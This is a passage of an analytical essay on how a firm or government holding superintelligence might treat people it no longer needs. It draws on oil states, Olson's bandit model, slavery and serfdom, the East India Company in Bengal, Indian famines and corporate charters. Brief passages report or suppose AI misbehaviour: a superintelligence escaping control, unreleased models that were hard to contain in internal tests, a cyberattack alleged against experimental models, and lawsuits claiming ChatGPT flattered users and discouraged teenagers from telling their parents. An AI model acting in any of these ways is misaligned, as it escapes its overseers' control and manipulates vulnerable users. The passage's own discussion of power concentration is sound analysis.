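People in countries with similar oil wealth have lived very different lives. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty.

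Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in Dhofar province. His hospitals and schools may therefore be poor evidence of how much he cared for his subjects, though an autocrat who fears a revolt can also be kind.

Norway did better still. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with a competent and fairly honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norwegians already had power over their government when the money arrived, so they could insist on a share of it. Their experience is a better guide to how insiders would fare under superintelligence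 than to how outsiders would.

Researchers disagree about whether oil causes the curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, some of them back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Perhaps badly governed countries depend on oil because they have failed to develop other industries. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harm appears only from the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil from foreign companies and began to keep most of the income. If they are right, the curse depends on whether rulers can live without taxing their people, as we would expect from the break-even condition. The evidence is suggestive, but even the most oil-rich rulers have needed human soldiers, so no oil state can show us what happens when a ruler no longer needs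 people.

### The cost of preventing a revolt

If outsiders' work loses its value, a holder may still spend on them out of fear. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal theory of why capitalism survives its crises, describes an elite that redistributes just enough to make revolution not worth attempting. The threat of revolution therefore determines how much people get, even though no revolution happens in the model. The theory draws on German history. In the 1880s, Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over. The paper also cites Aidt and Jensen (2014), who found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution threatened.

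An elite can break its promises once a threat has passed, so people who are briefly in a strong position do better to demand a vote or a constitutional right than a payment. Outsiders might never be in a strong position, even briefly, against a holder of superintelligence.

A ruler can also prevent revolt by making it harder to organise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, use the term "coordination goods" for things like a free press and freedom of assembly, which rebels need and businesses find useful. Suppressing them hurts the economy and so reduces tax revenue, but a ruler whose money comes from oil or foreign aid loses very little. Rulers with such income and a small coalition therefore tend to suppress these goods, while those who rely on taxing people's work more often make concessions. This is a political explanation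 of the resource curse, and it applies equally well to income from AI.

A holder without concern for outsiders will spend no more on keeping the peace than suppression would cost. If 0.1 units spent on surveillance would prevent as much unrest as 1 unit spent on clinics and schools, "unrest avoided" is worth at most 0.1 in the condition above. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will make suppression much cheaper, because states could spot nearly every major threat early and use cheap drones against armed uprisings. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of how people and AI affect each other, reports a model in which automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile.

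Weapons have shifted this balance before. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and rulers came to depend on them. According to research by MacInnes and colleagues (2024) that *The Intelligence Curse* summarises, power then became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. An army of machines would make rulers less dependent on ordinary people again.

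Some holders may still need a majority's approval. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs this approval but can pay to change what people think. The elite gains by dividing the public, because it can later swing a divided public either way, and AI speeds up the division by making persuasion cheaper. Rivals who take turns in power may prefer a more united public, but a single holder has no rivals. If it can change voters' opinions cheaply, those voters have little more power over it than outsiders do.

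### Whether human work would keep some value

Some economists are more hopeful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence that wants what people produce but gives no weight to their welfare. His paper is about an AI that has escaped control, but the model fits an obedient AI with an uncaring holder just as well.

The ruler in this model can steal everything at once and gain S. People then have little reason to work, and it gets only a small amount, s, in each later year. Or it can tax them moderately and get T every year. Let δ be the value today of one unit of income next year, so that a patient ruler has a δ close to 1. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

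δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, δ has to be at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI that never dies to be very patient, and so to rule as "a rational autocrat". A human holder might be less patient. Thompson adds that people have some power even over a ruler who plans to steal once and leave, because they can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves, which forces the ruler to pay in advance for anything worth having.

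These results depend on people producing something the ruler wants. Thompson thinks they would, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that did everything better than people could gain by leaving dull work to them and spending its own time on harder problems. This argument is weak if the holder can build more machines for the dull work. People also need food, land and energy, which the holder might prefer to use for something else. Olson describes a similar calculation among hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to keep slaves because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile.

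Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal from people. It might still harm them by accident, for instance through pollution, and he suggests they could pay it to stop. But if it needed nothing from them, they would probably have nothing to pay it with.

### When being needed made things worse

Thompson extends his argument to slavery. He reasons that a patient slave-owner would feed, give medical care to and even educate slaves if this raised their output, and would avoid pointless cruelty. But real slave-owners often feared education more than they valued it. Several American states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, because literate slaves could forge passes and plan revolts.

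King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908. In the 1890s, bicycle and car tyres created a boom in rubber, and Leopold needed people to collect it from wild vines in the Congo's forests. His state claimed the rubber and set quotas for each village. Soldiers held women hostage until the men delivered. They burned villages that fell short, and cut hands off the dead and sometimes the living, often to show their officers that they had not wasted bullets. Nobody knows how many people died from violence, hunger and disease, but some estimates run to ten million.

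Leopold had a monopoly but did not behave like Olson's settled bandit, partly because he had little reason to be patient. Collectors were destroying the vines, and plantations in other countries would soon bring the price down. His agents earned commissions on the rubber they collected and went home after a few years, so they behaved like roving bandits. The work also required no schooling, and an overseer could check it with a pair of scales. Violence can increase output in this kind of work, but it is much less likely to improve skilled work such as engineering.

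Leopold also reigned over Belgium, where he had to work with a parliament. After a general strike in 1893, the parliament gave every man over 25 at least one vote. Leopold needed the labour of both peoples, but Belgians could stop work and survive, while his soldiers used force against Congolese villagers who tried to do the same.

Russia had plenty of land and too few people to farm it, so landowners bound their peasants to keep their labour. A peasant with a harsh lord could still leave for a better one until a law code of 1649 tied peasants to their lords for good. The economist Evsey Domar (1970) concluded from such cases that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, because free peasants would farm the free land for themselves. Russian landowners could sell their serfs, flog them and send them into the army. But they also had an interest in keeping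 their serfs alive, and a decree of 1734 obliged them to feed them in years of famine.

Labour became scarce in England too, after the Black Death killed perhaps 40% of the population in the fourteenth century. Parliament tried to hold wages down, but landlords competed for workers, who moved to whoever paid more, and serfdom gradually disappeared. Domar admitted that scarcity alone could not explain why the two countries went opposite ways. Being needed helped workers only if they could leave. Nobody could leave a single holder of superintelligence without its permission, so outsiders whose work it still wanted might end up trapped, more like Russian serfs than English labourers, and might be worse off than if it had no use for them.

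A holder that no longer needs outsiders loses one reason to invest in them and one reason to exploit them. How they fare then depends on how much the holder cares about them and how strongly it demands that they conform. A holder that cares enough will go on providing for them. One that neither cares about them nor demands conformity has no reason to put them to work or feed them, although it may still want their land. Outsiders whose labour isn't needed are not necessarily free either, since governments have held peoples as wards while hardly wanting their labour.

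Rulers' need for their subjects has also limited how far they would go to enforce conformity. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants fled, and many took their skills to his rivals. A holder that did not need anyone's skills could exile or confine unbelievers without losing anything it valued.

### Mistaking need for concern

Silicon Valley companies have offered programmers high salaries, free meals and free laundry. *The Intelligence Curse* attributes these perks to a shortage of programmers, and notes that AI's progress in programming has begun to end that shortage. Anyone who took the perks for kindness would have badly misjudged how the companies would treat staff they could replace.

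How a holder already treats people who neither benefit nor threaten it is better evidence of how it would treat outsiders it did not need. A state that pays for the lifelong care of a child who will never be able to work does not do so for the child's future output, but it may do so for the parents' votes. Care for refugees in distant countries is stronger evidence because they have no vote in that state, though helping them may still serve a purpose, such as keeping them from travelling further.

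The opposite mistake is to treat exploitation as hatred. Leopold wanted rubber, and little evidence suggests that he wanted the Congolese to suffer for its own sake. If he had owned machines to collect the rubber, he might have ignored the Congolese. A movement that persecutes people against its own interests is more worrying, because it would have even less reason to stop once it no longer needed them.

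The holder's need for outsiders also has to be judged separately for each group, because it may need some much more than others. For some years it might depend heavily on technicians who maintain chip factories in Taiwan, and hardly at all on farmers in Chad. Average income could rise while the farmers lost their last means of bargaining.

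## Judging a profit-seeking firm

A firm deals with most outsiders as customers, and it wants their money. Someone whose work has lost its value may still matter to a firm if she has savings, a pension or a government payment to spend. Her need for the product matters much less, since a drug company, for example, earns nothing by curing a patient who cannot pay, however ill he is.

### Who gets served at what price

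Suppose 100 people need a medical treatment that costs a firm 1 unit per person to supply. Forty of them can pay up to 10, another forty up to 3, and the last twenty only 0.5.

A single seller that must charge everyone the same price has two prices worth considering. At 10, it gets forty customers and makes 9 on each, for a profit of 360. At 3, it gets eighty customers but makes only 2 on each, for a profit of 160. It therefore charges 10 and turns sixty people away, although forty of them could have paid three times what their treatment costs.

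A firm that knew what each person could afford would make more profit by setting personal prices. It would charge the first forty people 10 and the next forty 3, for a profit of 40 × 9 + 40 × 2 = 440. An AI that handled people's correspondence and bank accounts could probably guess these limits quite well. Eighty people would now get treatment, but each would pay the most they could, so none would gain financially. If several firms competed instead, they would undercut each other until the price was close to 1. The same eighty people would get treatment and keep nearly all of the 440.

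Now let wages vanish, so that only five people can pay 10 and the other ninety-five have nothing.

| Situation | Price | People served | Firm's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, one price | 10 | 40 | 360 | 0 |
| One seller, personal prices | 10 or 3 | 80 | 440 | 0 |
| Several competing sellers | Just above 1 | 80 | Near 0 | Near 440 |
| One seller, after wages vanish | 10 | 5 | 45 | 0 |

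A firm that cares only about profit would likely neglect, by default, the ninety-five people it no longer serves. It has nothing against them, but it has no reason to consider them.

Cheaper technology would not necessarily make the treatment available to more people. If the treatment cost 0.1 instead of 1, a single seller with a single price would still charge 10 in the first situation, because it would earn 396 at that price, compared with 232 at a price of 3 and 40 at a price of 0.5. Competing sellers would serve all 100 people at that cost, but they would still sell nothing to someone with no money.

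Giving people money works better. Suppose each of the ninety-five receives a grant of 2, and the treatment again costs 1. A single seller would make a profit of 45 by charging 10 and 100 by charging 2, so it would charge 2 and treat everyone, taking the whole grant. If sellers competed, the price would fall to about 1 and recipients would keep half the grant.

A single firm would not pay for the grants itself, because for each person it would hand out 2, get 2 back and spend 1 on the treatment, losing 1. The business owners in Saint-Paul's model support a basic income to keep their customers, but a firm that owns everything cannot get richer by giving people the money to buy its products. The money for the grants has to come from property that outsiders already own, or from somebody who can make the firm pay.

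Both protections, competition and government spending, helped poor patients get HIV treatment. In 2000 the standard combination of drugs cost more than $10,000 a year, far more than most African patients could afford. The next year Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered a version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year per patient. Even that was too much for many patients, and treatment reached millions of people only after rich governments began to pay for it. If a firm controlled superintelligence and had no rivals, there would be no competing manufacturer to offer a lower price and no independent government with money to pay for treatment.

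### When a firm can use the AI itself

AI companies sell access to their models partly because their customers can do things with them that the companies cannot. A car maker, for example, has factories, engineers and dealers. If an hour of computing sells for $10 and the AI company could earn only $6 by using the hour itself, it will sell the hour. Once its AI can design the car and run the factory, the same hour might earn it $15, and it will stop selling computing time and start selling cars. Later it may not want to sell cars either, if it already has the land, energy and minerals it would have bought with the money.

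No leading AI company is known to have withdrawn from the market for this reason, but some are considering keeping their best models to themselves for safety. In late November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described them to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

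OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility also covers how it trains and uses models itself. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The employees fear models that escape control, and if they are right, outsiders are better off without public access. But internal-only use would also give a few people much stronger AI than anyone else has, which is one of the routes to a coup described in the Forethought report. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a firm was holding a model back for safety or for its own advantage. One clue is whether the firm keeps using the model itself. A company that considers a model too dangerous to sell,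 but lets it design products, trade in markets or build the next model, has prevented misuse by customers but done little about the other dangers.

Outsiders might still receive some of what such a model produces. Mills reports that companies could offer access through products in fields such as science and mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and everyone can now read the proof. A company might be less willing to publish a cheap way to make steel. If outsiders could see only the results the firm chose to release, they would not know what else it had.

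### How customers could end up in custody

While outsiders still have money, a firm can profit by making its product hard to give up. For example, an AI doctor might be so much cheaper and better than a town's clinic that the clinic closes. In the first year, patients who dislike the firm's terms can go back to their old doctor. Ten years later, she has retired and nobody has trained to replace her. The firm can then raise its fees, demand patients' medical records or treat only those who follow its advice, and patients can't refuse because they have no other doctor. This can happen without anyone planning it, and even if the care is excellent.

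A chatbot can also be hard to leave because it feels like a friend. Eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that this encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of those four states also say ChatGPT can encourage unhealthy relationships. Other claims, about dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and violence, are more serious but have less to do with dependence.

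Arizona's complaint bears most directly on custody. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If Arizona can prove this, it would matter more than long hours of use, because a teenager who talks to nobody else has nobody to suggest that she stop.

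OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity. The average is a fair answer to the claim that ChatGPT has captured a generation, but it could hide a small group of vulnerable teenagers who use it heavily. If 95% of teenagers spent 5 minutes a day on it and 5% spent 200 minutes, the average would still be under 15.

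The states have not yet proved their allegations, and Fortune notes that all the incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says that some of that version's protections do not work as intended.

Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has also defended leaving people free to take risks. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as telling Politico that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. Bird said that she and her colleagues refused to accept that. Altman's view could reflect real respect for people's choices, but it also suits a company that earns money from those choices. We can therefore infer little from it about how the company would treat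 people if their freedom became expensive for it.

A firm has a reason to make people dependent on it only if they have something it wants. It might therefore keep the rich comfortable but dependent while neglecting the poor. If its customers later lost their incomes, or if the firm stopped needing sales, it could neglect them too. People who had lost their clinics and schools by then would be worse off than people who had never relied on the firm.

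### A company that governed Bengal

No firm has controlled superintelligence, but the English East India Company governed tens of millions of people. It had shareholders in London, a monopoly on British trade with Asia and its own army. It defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The Company spent part of the taxes on Bengali cloth and silk, which it sold in Europe, so Bengalis were in effect paying for their own exports.

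The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the Company's directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, which would be up to ten million people. The historian Rajat Datta has argued for a much lower number, perhaps a little over one million. According to W. W. Hunter's *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868), the Company gave up less than 5% of the land tax in the famine year and added 10% for the next. Hastings reported that it collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because its officials had used force to keep the revenue up. The Company paid shareholders a dividend of 12.5% in 1771.

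Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the drought would have caused a shortage in any case, but that restrictions the Company's employees placed on the rice trade had perhaps turned the shortage into a famine. He called government by an exclusive company of merchants "perhaps, the worst of all governments for any country whatever".

His reason was a conflict of interest. A ruler who lives on taxes gains when his subjects sell their goods at a good price and buy imports cheaply, because they then have more income to tax. But a merchant with a monopoly gains by paying them little and charging them a lot. The Company was both ruler and merchant, and Smith thought it behaved mostly like a merchant. He had heard of officials who ordered peasants to plough up fields of poppies and sow grain, supposedly to prevent a food shortage but really to get a better price for opium they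 had in stock. At other times they had grain ploughed up to make room for poppies.

Smith blamed the system more than the men. Employees went to Bengal to make a fortune and go home, and once they had left, an earthquake could have swallowed the country without affecting them. Many shareholders bought stock for the vote, which helped them get jobs in India for friends and relatives. They too had little reason to care how Bengal was governed.

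The conflict of interest Smith described would apply to a firm that held superintelligence, because the firm would have a government's power over outsiders and set the prices they paid. Its shareholders might be as removed from the people it affected as the East India Company's were from the people of Bengal.

Two other causes of Bengal's misery would probably disappear. The Company taxed starving people because it needed the money. A firm whose AI did all the work would not need their money, so in a drought it would be more likely to ignore people than to tax them. The Company also had poor control over its employees. Letters took about six months to travel between London and Calcutta, and officials traded on their own account in the meantime. An obedient AI would not try to enrich itself, so outsiders would suffer much less corruption, but it would also carry out the owners' wishes much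 more thoroughly than the Company's officials did.

Famine relief would also be far cheaper for such a firm than it was in 1770, when grain had to travel by boat and ox cart, so the firm would pay for it with less concern for the victims than was needed then.

The East India Company's record in Bengal doesn't clearly show that firms rule worse than governments. The British Crown took over the Company's territories in 1858, and millions of Indians died in the famine of 1876 to 1878 while officials limited spending on relief.

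Parliament eventually brought the Company under control. It passed a law to regulate it in 1773, put a government board above it in 1784, and ended its trade in 1833. Parliament could do this because the Company depended on Britain for its charter and, at times, for loans and warships. But the process took 85 years, from the first act to the Crown's takeover, and the worst famine came before it began.

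### The case for a firm

Bostrom nevertheless tentatively prefers firms to a national project. Under his open global investment model, one or more listed companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or impose punitive taxes. In one version, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and two other classes carry 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone may buy the ordinary shares, while the others could be reserved for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. A single foreign country might own up to about 20%.

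He expects profit to drive such a company, though its shareholders' other interests would influence it more than usual. A shoe company's products seldom harm its shareholders, but AGI could change the world that an AGI company's shareholders live in, so they might vote against a profitable plan that would make their own lives worse.

This helps more when votes are widely spread. Suppose a plan would bring in $10 billion but harm everyone's health, and each person would pay $500 to avoid the harm. An investor who owns a hundred-millionth of the company would receive $100 and should vote against the plan. A founder who owns 2% would receive $200 million and, if he thought only of himself, would vote for it. Wide ownership would protect everyone in this case, including people who own nothing, because the harm falls on shareholders too. Founders' control of the vote, as at Anthropic, weakens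 that protection. If the plan would harm only people in a region where nobody owns shares, even small investors would have a financial reason to approve it.

A profit-seeking firm also has little interest in what people believe or how they pray, and would rather sell to everyone. The East India Company largely kept Christian missionaries out of its territories because it feared they would cause unrest and disrupt trade, until Parliament made it admit them in 1813. Such a firm's demand for conformity in the toy score is close to zero, and it would be unlikely to confine people in order to save their souls.

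Some profit-seeking firms also act on their leaders' views about how people should live. In 1914 Henry Ford offered his workers five dollars a day, about twice the usual wage, but they received the full amount only if his inspectors approved of how they lived. The inspectors visited workers' homes and asked about drinking, cleanliness and savings. Ford had a business reason for this, since he wanted reliable workers, but he also had strong views about how people ought to live. A firm without rivals would be much freer to act on its leader's views than Ford was.

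The most hopeful argument for outsiders is that there might be a vast amount to give away. Bostrom imagines a person who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and shares 0.1% of them, or one galaxy, among everyone now alive. If that galaxy has about 100 billion stars, each of 8 billion people would get more than ten solar systems. One slightly generous large investor might therefore be enough, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that at least one current investor in the leading AI companies is that generous.

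Bostrom cautions that there may be other claimants to those galaxies, that philanthropists may behave differently after such a great change, and that many people want to have more than others do, which no number of galaxies can satisfy. The argument is weaker still if a single holder controls the AI, because shareholders can give away only what they receive, and nobody could force the people who command the AI to pay dividends. The argument would then work only if one of those people were generous.

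Bostrom's model also relies on the firm being subject to law. The host government can block dangerous products, halt development until the company meets safety standards, and place its own officials inside, but only while it can still overpower the company. Bostrom says the model is mainly for the stage before full superintelligence, and he hopes decision-makers will know better what to do when full superintelligence arrives. His proposal is therefore stronger as a way to choose a good holder than as a way to restrain one. If a government breaks its promise not to seize the company, outsiders will have to deal with that government as the holder instead.

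### What could turn profit into care

A public-benefit charter is the mildest remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Bostrom says that such a charter gives a board more room to sacrifice profit for ethical reasons, though he adds that ordinary boards already have a good deal of room to do so. But the charter lets directors help outsiders without obliging them to do very much.

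Outsiders also have no right to enforce the balancing duty. Delaware lets only shareholders sue over it, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At $110 a share, $2 million is about 18,000 Anthropic shares. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a company that neglects its public mission, but under this rule they would have to buy shares first.

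OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public-benefit company. California sued both in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development before safety, and that this led to a cyberattack by its experimental models in July. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If these allegations are true, OpenAI's charitable structure did not prevent any of this, even while the company faced courts, competitors and a state of 39 million people. The lawsuit relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, which also apply to firms with no public mission.

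Nonprofit ownership can change who receives the profits without changing how the firm earns them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and gives large sums to medical research. In 2024 the company's list price for a month of the diabetes drug Ozempic was about $970 in the United States and about $60 in Germany. Patients whom the charity's giving doesn't help are ordinary customers of the firm. In the United States, a state attorney general can usually sue a charity that abandons its purpose, but this protection depends on the attorney general's willingness and ability to act.

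A windfall commitment is a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, made before the firm knows whether it will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, gives an illustrative schedule in which a firm gives away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and a firm made $20 trillion in annual profit, it would owe $9 billion on the second band, $1.8 trillion on the third and $5 trillion on the fourth. Divided among 8 billion people, that is about $850 each a year, which would change the lives of the poorest but would not replace most people's wages.

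Making such a promise early is attractive because a firm that thinks it has a 1% chance of making $20 trillion can promise a third of it at little expected cost and gain some goodwill today. If the money arrives, keeping the promise will cost the firm almost $7 trillion. A court could enforce the promise if it were a binding contract and the firm still obeyed courts.

The firm might also never record the profits. If it uses its AI to build what its owners want instead of selling anything, it may have no sales and therefore no profit. It could control most of the world's resources and owe nothing under the windfall schedule. A tax on profits would fail for the same reason. A tax on land, energy or computing power would be harder to avoid, because inspectors can find a power station even if it sells no electricity.

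Taxes are the best established of these remedies, and Bostrom relies on them to spread the benefits of AGI well beyond shareholders. If AGI produced as much wealth as he imagines, a rich country could support everyone in the world by giving a fraction of one percent of its national income as foreign aid. But the government that collects a tax decides how to spend it. From 1767 the East India Company paid the British Treasury £400,000 a year out of its new revenues from Bengal. None of this money was meant for Bengal, and it gave Parliament a financial interest in the Company's continued success there.

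All these remedies need someone who can make the firm comply, which today may be a court, a tax office or an attorney general. If the firm had superintelligence and no rivals, these bodies could act against it only with its permission. Outsiders would therefore do better to receive some assets or powers before then than to rely on a promise about what happens afterward.

One of Bostrom's suggestions might be adapted to make an AI company pay what it had promised. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of the countries kept sending signed messages. If ten of fifteen countries had to approve, any six could shut the company down. Bostrom proposes this to stop the US government from seizing the company, but the countries could also withhold their messages if the company failed to pay. They would have to inspect it closely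 and act early, because the keys would be useless once the company had built data centres that could run without them.

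## Judging a national government

A government owes more to some outsiders than to others. Citizens who have no say over its AI can usually still vote on other matters, go to court and remain in the country. Foreigners can do few of these things, and politicians seldom lose office for treating them badly. A government might look after its citizens and confine foreigners, so we need to judge its treatment of each group separately.

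### What a government needs from its own citizens

In 1741 David Hume asked why the many obey the few, although the many are always stronger. He concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to win over his own soldiers, the mamluks.

A sultan with robot soldiers could rule without the loyalty of his mamluks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei expects powerful AI to end today's autocrats' dependence on human enforcers in the same way. The AI might also list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and gradually persuade people to be loyal.

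| What the government wants | Who supplies it now | Once AI can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxpayers | AI-run industry can supply it |
| Force and administration | Soldiers and officials | AI can supply both |
| Order | Citizens who choose not to rebel | The government still wants it, but surveillance may cost less than services |
| Legitimacy, the belief that it has a right to rule | Citizens, soldiers and officials | Less useful, though a ruler may still want admiration |
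| Votes | The electorate | Still necessary, as long as leaders who lose elections have to leave |

Of the things a government needs from its citizens, votes are what it would most likely still need if it controlled superintelligence. Pensioners already show that people can do well politically without working. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve the retired, account for about a third of US federal spending. This is partly because older Americans vote in large numbers, but also because they paid into these programs for decades and younger voters expect to grow old.

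Puerto Rico is a closer comparison. Its people, about three million of them, are US citizens, but while they live on the island they cannot vote for president and have no voting member of Congress. Congress also excludes them from Supplemental Security Income, a monthly payment to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. A Puerto Rican who moves to Florida can get both the vote and the payment. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion by eight to one in 2022, mainly because islanders are exempt from most federal income taxes. They receive other federal benefits, so citizenship brings some benefit even without a vote.

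### Famine in India before and after independence

The best-known evidence that votes protect poor people comes from India. Famine killed huge numbers of people in Bengal under the East India Company, and famines continued after the British Crown took over in 1858, including one that killed about a million people in Orissa in 1866.

Officials could prevent such deaths when they tried. When the rains failed in Bihar in 1873, Sir Richard Temple imported nearly half a million tons of rice from Burma, and hardly anyone starved. His superiors thought he had spent far too much, and when they sent him to a larger famine in Madras in 1877, they told him to economise. He cut the daily wage for men on relief works to a pound of grain and a small coin. By the government's own estimate, more than five million people died in British territory between 1876 and 1878.

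The last great famine under British rule killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943. Amartya Sen, an economist who saw it as a child, argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice beyond what farm labourers could pay. Other scholars, including Peter Bowbrick and Mark Tauger, think Sen relied on bad crop figures and that the harvest had failed.

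Independent India has had severe droughts since 1947 but no famine on that scale. During the Maharashtra drought of 1970 to 1973, the state employed nearly five million people on public works at the peak. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen attributes this record to democracy and claims that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Newspapers report where people are hungry, and voters punish a government that does nothing. Famine rarely threatens more than 5 or 10% of a population, so nearly any government can afford to prevent it if it has a reason to.

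Several cases cast doubt on that claim. Paul Brass (1986) studied the Bihar crisis of 1966 and 1967 and found that politicians' interests shaped whether and when they called it a famine. Officials declared one only in April 1967, after an election had brought a new party coalition to power. Demographers have since found signs of many extra deaths in Maharashtra too, possibly around 100,000. Malawi had a famine in 2002, eight years after its first multiparty election, though Sen's defenders can reply that its democracy barely functioned.

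Other things had changed besides democracy. In the 1880s the British wrote famine codes that specified when officials should open relief works and what they should pay. India had no famine on the scale of 1876 between 1902 and 1943, though Indians still could not remove their rulers. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson (2010) found that poor rains caused far fewer deaths in districts that railways had reached. In 1966 India received about a fifth of the American wheat crop. Rules, transport and foreign help can evidently save people who have no vote, but they were not enough in 1943, when the government had a war to fight.

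Elections have done less to prevent hunger that kills slowly. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate. Every eight years, that came to more deaths than in China's famine of 1958 to 1961. Newspapers and voters paid much more attention to famines than to children who died of diarrhoea in ordinary years.

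Superintelligence would change one half of Sen's explanation. A government that had it would not need newspapers to find out who was hungry, because its AI could tell it immediately. But the government would still need a reason to act, either that voters could remove it or that it cared.

### Whether the vote would survive

A citizen whose vote can change the AI's instructions is only partly an outsider. But elections remove leaders because soldiers and officials stop obeying a leader who loses. If the army consists of machines that obey the president, a president who loses can stay in office. Whether the country was a democracy or an autocracy would then depend on whom the AI obeyed after the election.

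An autocrat with an AI army would need almost nothing from his people. He might not even need a winning coalition, the small group of supporters who keep an autocrat in power according to selectorate theory. Such a ruler could still be generous. Qatar's emir provides his citizens with free health care, free schooling and well-paid public jobs, although gas earns most of the country's money and foreigners do most of the work. But Qatari citizens are only about a tenth of the population, which limits the cost of these benefits, and the ruling family wants the support of the leading tribes. Until 2018, most of the foreign workers needed their employer's permission to leave the country. Their lack of citizenship mattered more to them than whether Qatar was a democracy.

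Amodei ranks the groups he most fears might use AI to seize power. He considers how much AI they have, how much political power they start with, and whether they have a history of repression.

| Rank | Group | Amodei's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | It combines strong AI, autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state |
| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that governments could get around the usual safeguards |
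| 3 | Other non-democracies with large data centres | They could seize the data centres, but cannot develop leading models |
| 4 | AI companies | They have models, expertise and millions of users, but not a state's legitimacy or infrastructure |

He says that, as the head of an AI company, he finds it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies. Much of the list also matches his own interests. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, to whom he wants the United States to stop selling chips, and it benefits from AI companies being ranked last. The order may still be right, and the Forethought note on world government also predicts that a state would overpower a private firm. But his interests are a reason to give more weight to his arguments than to his authority.

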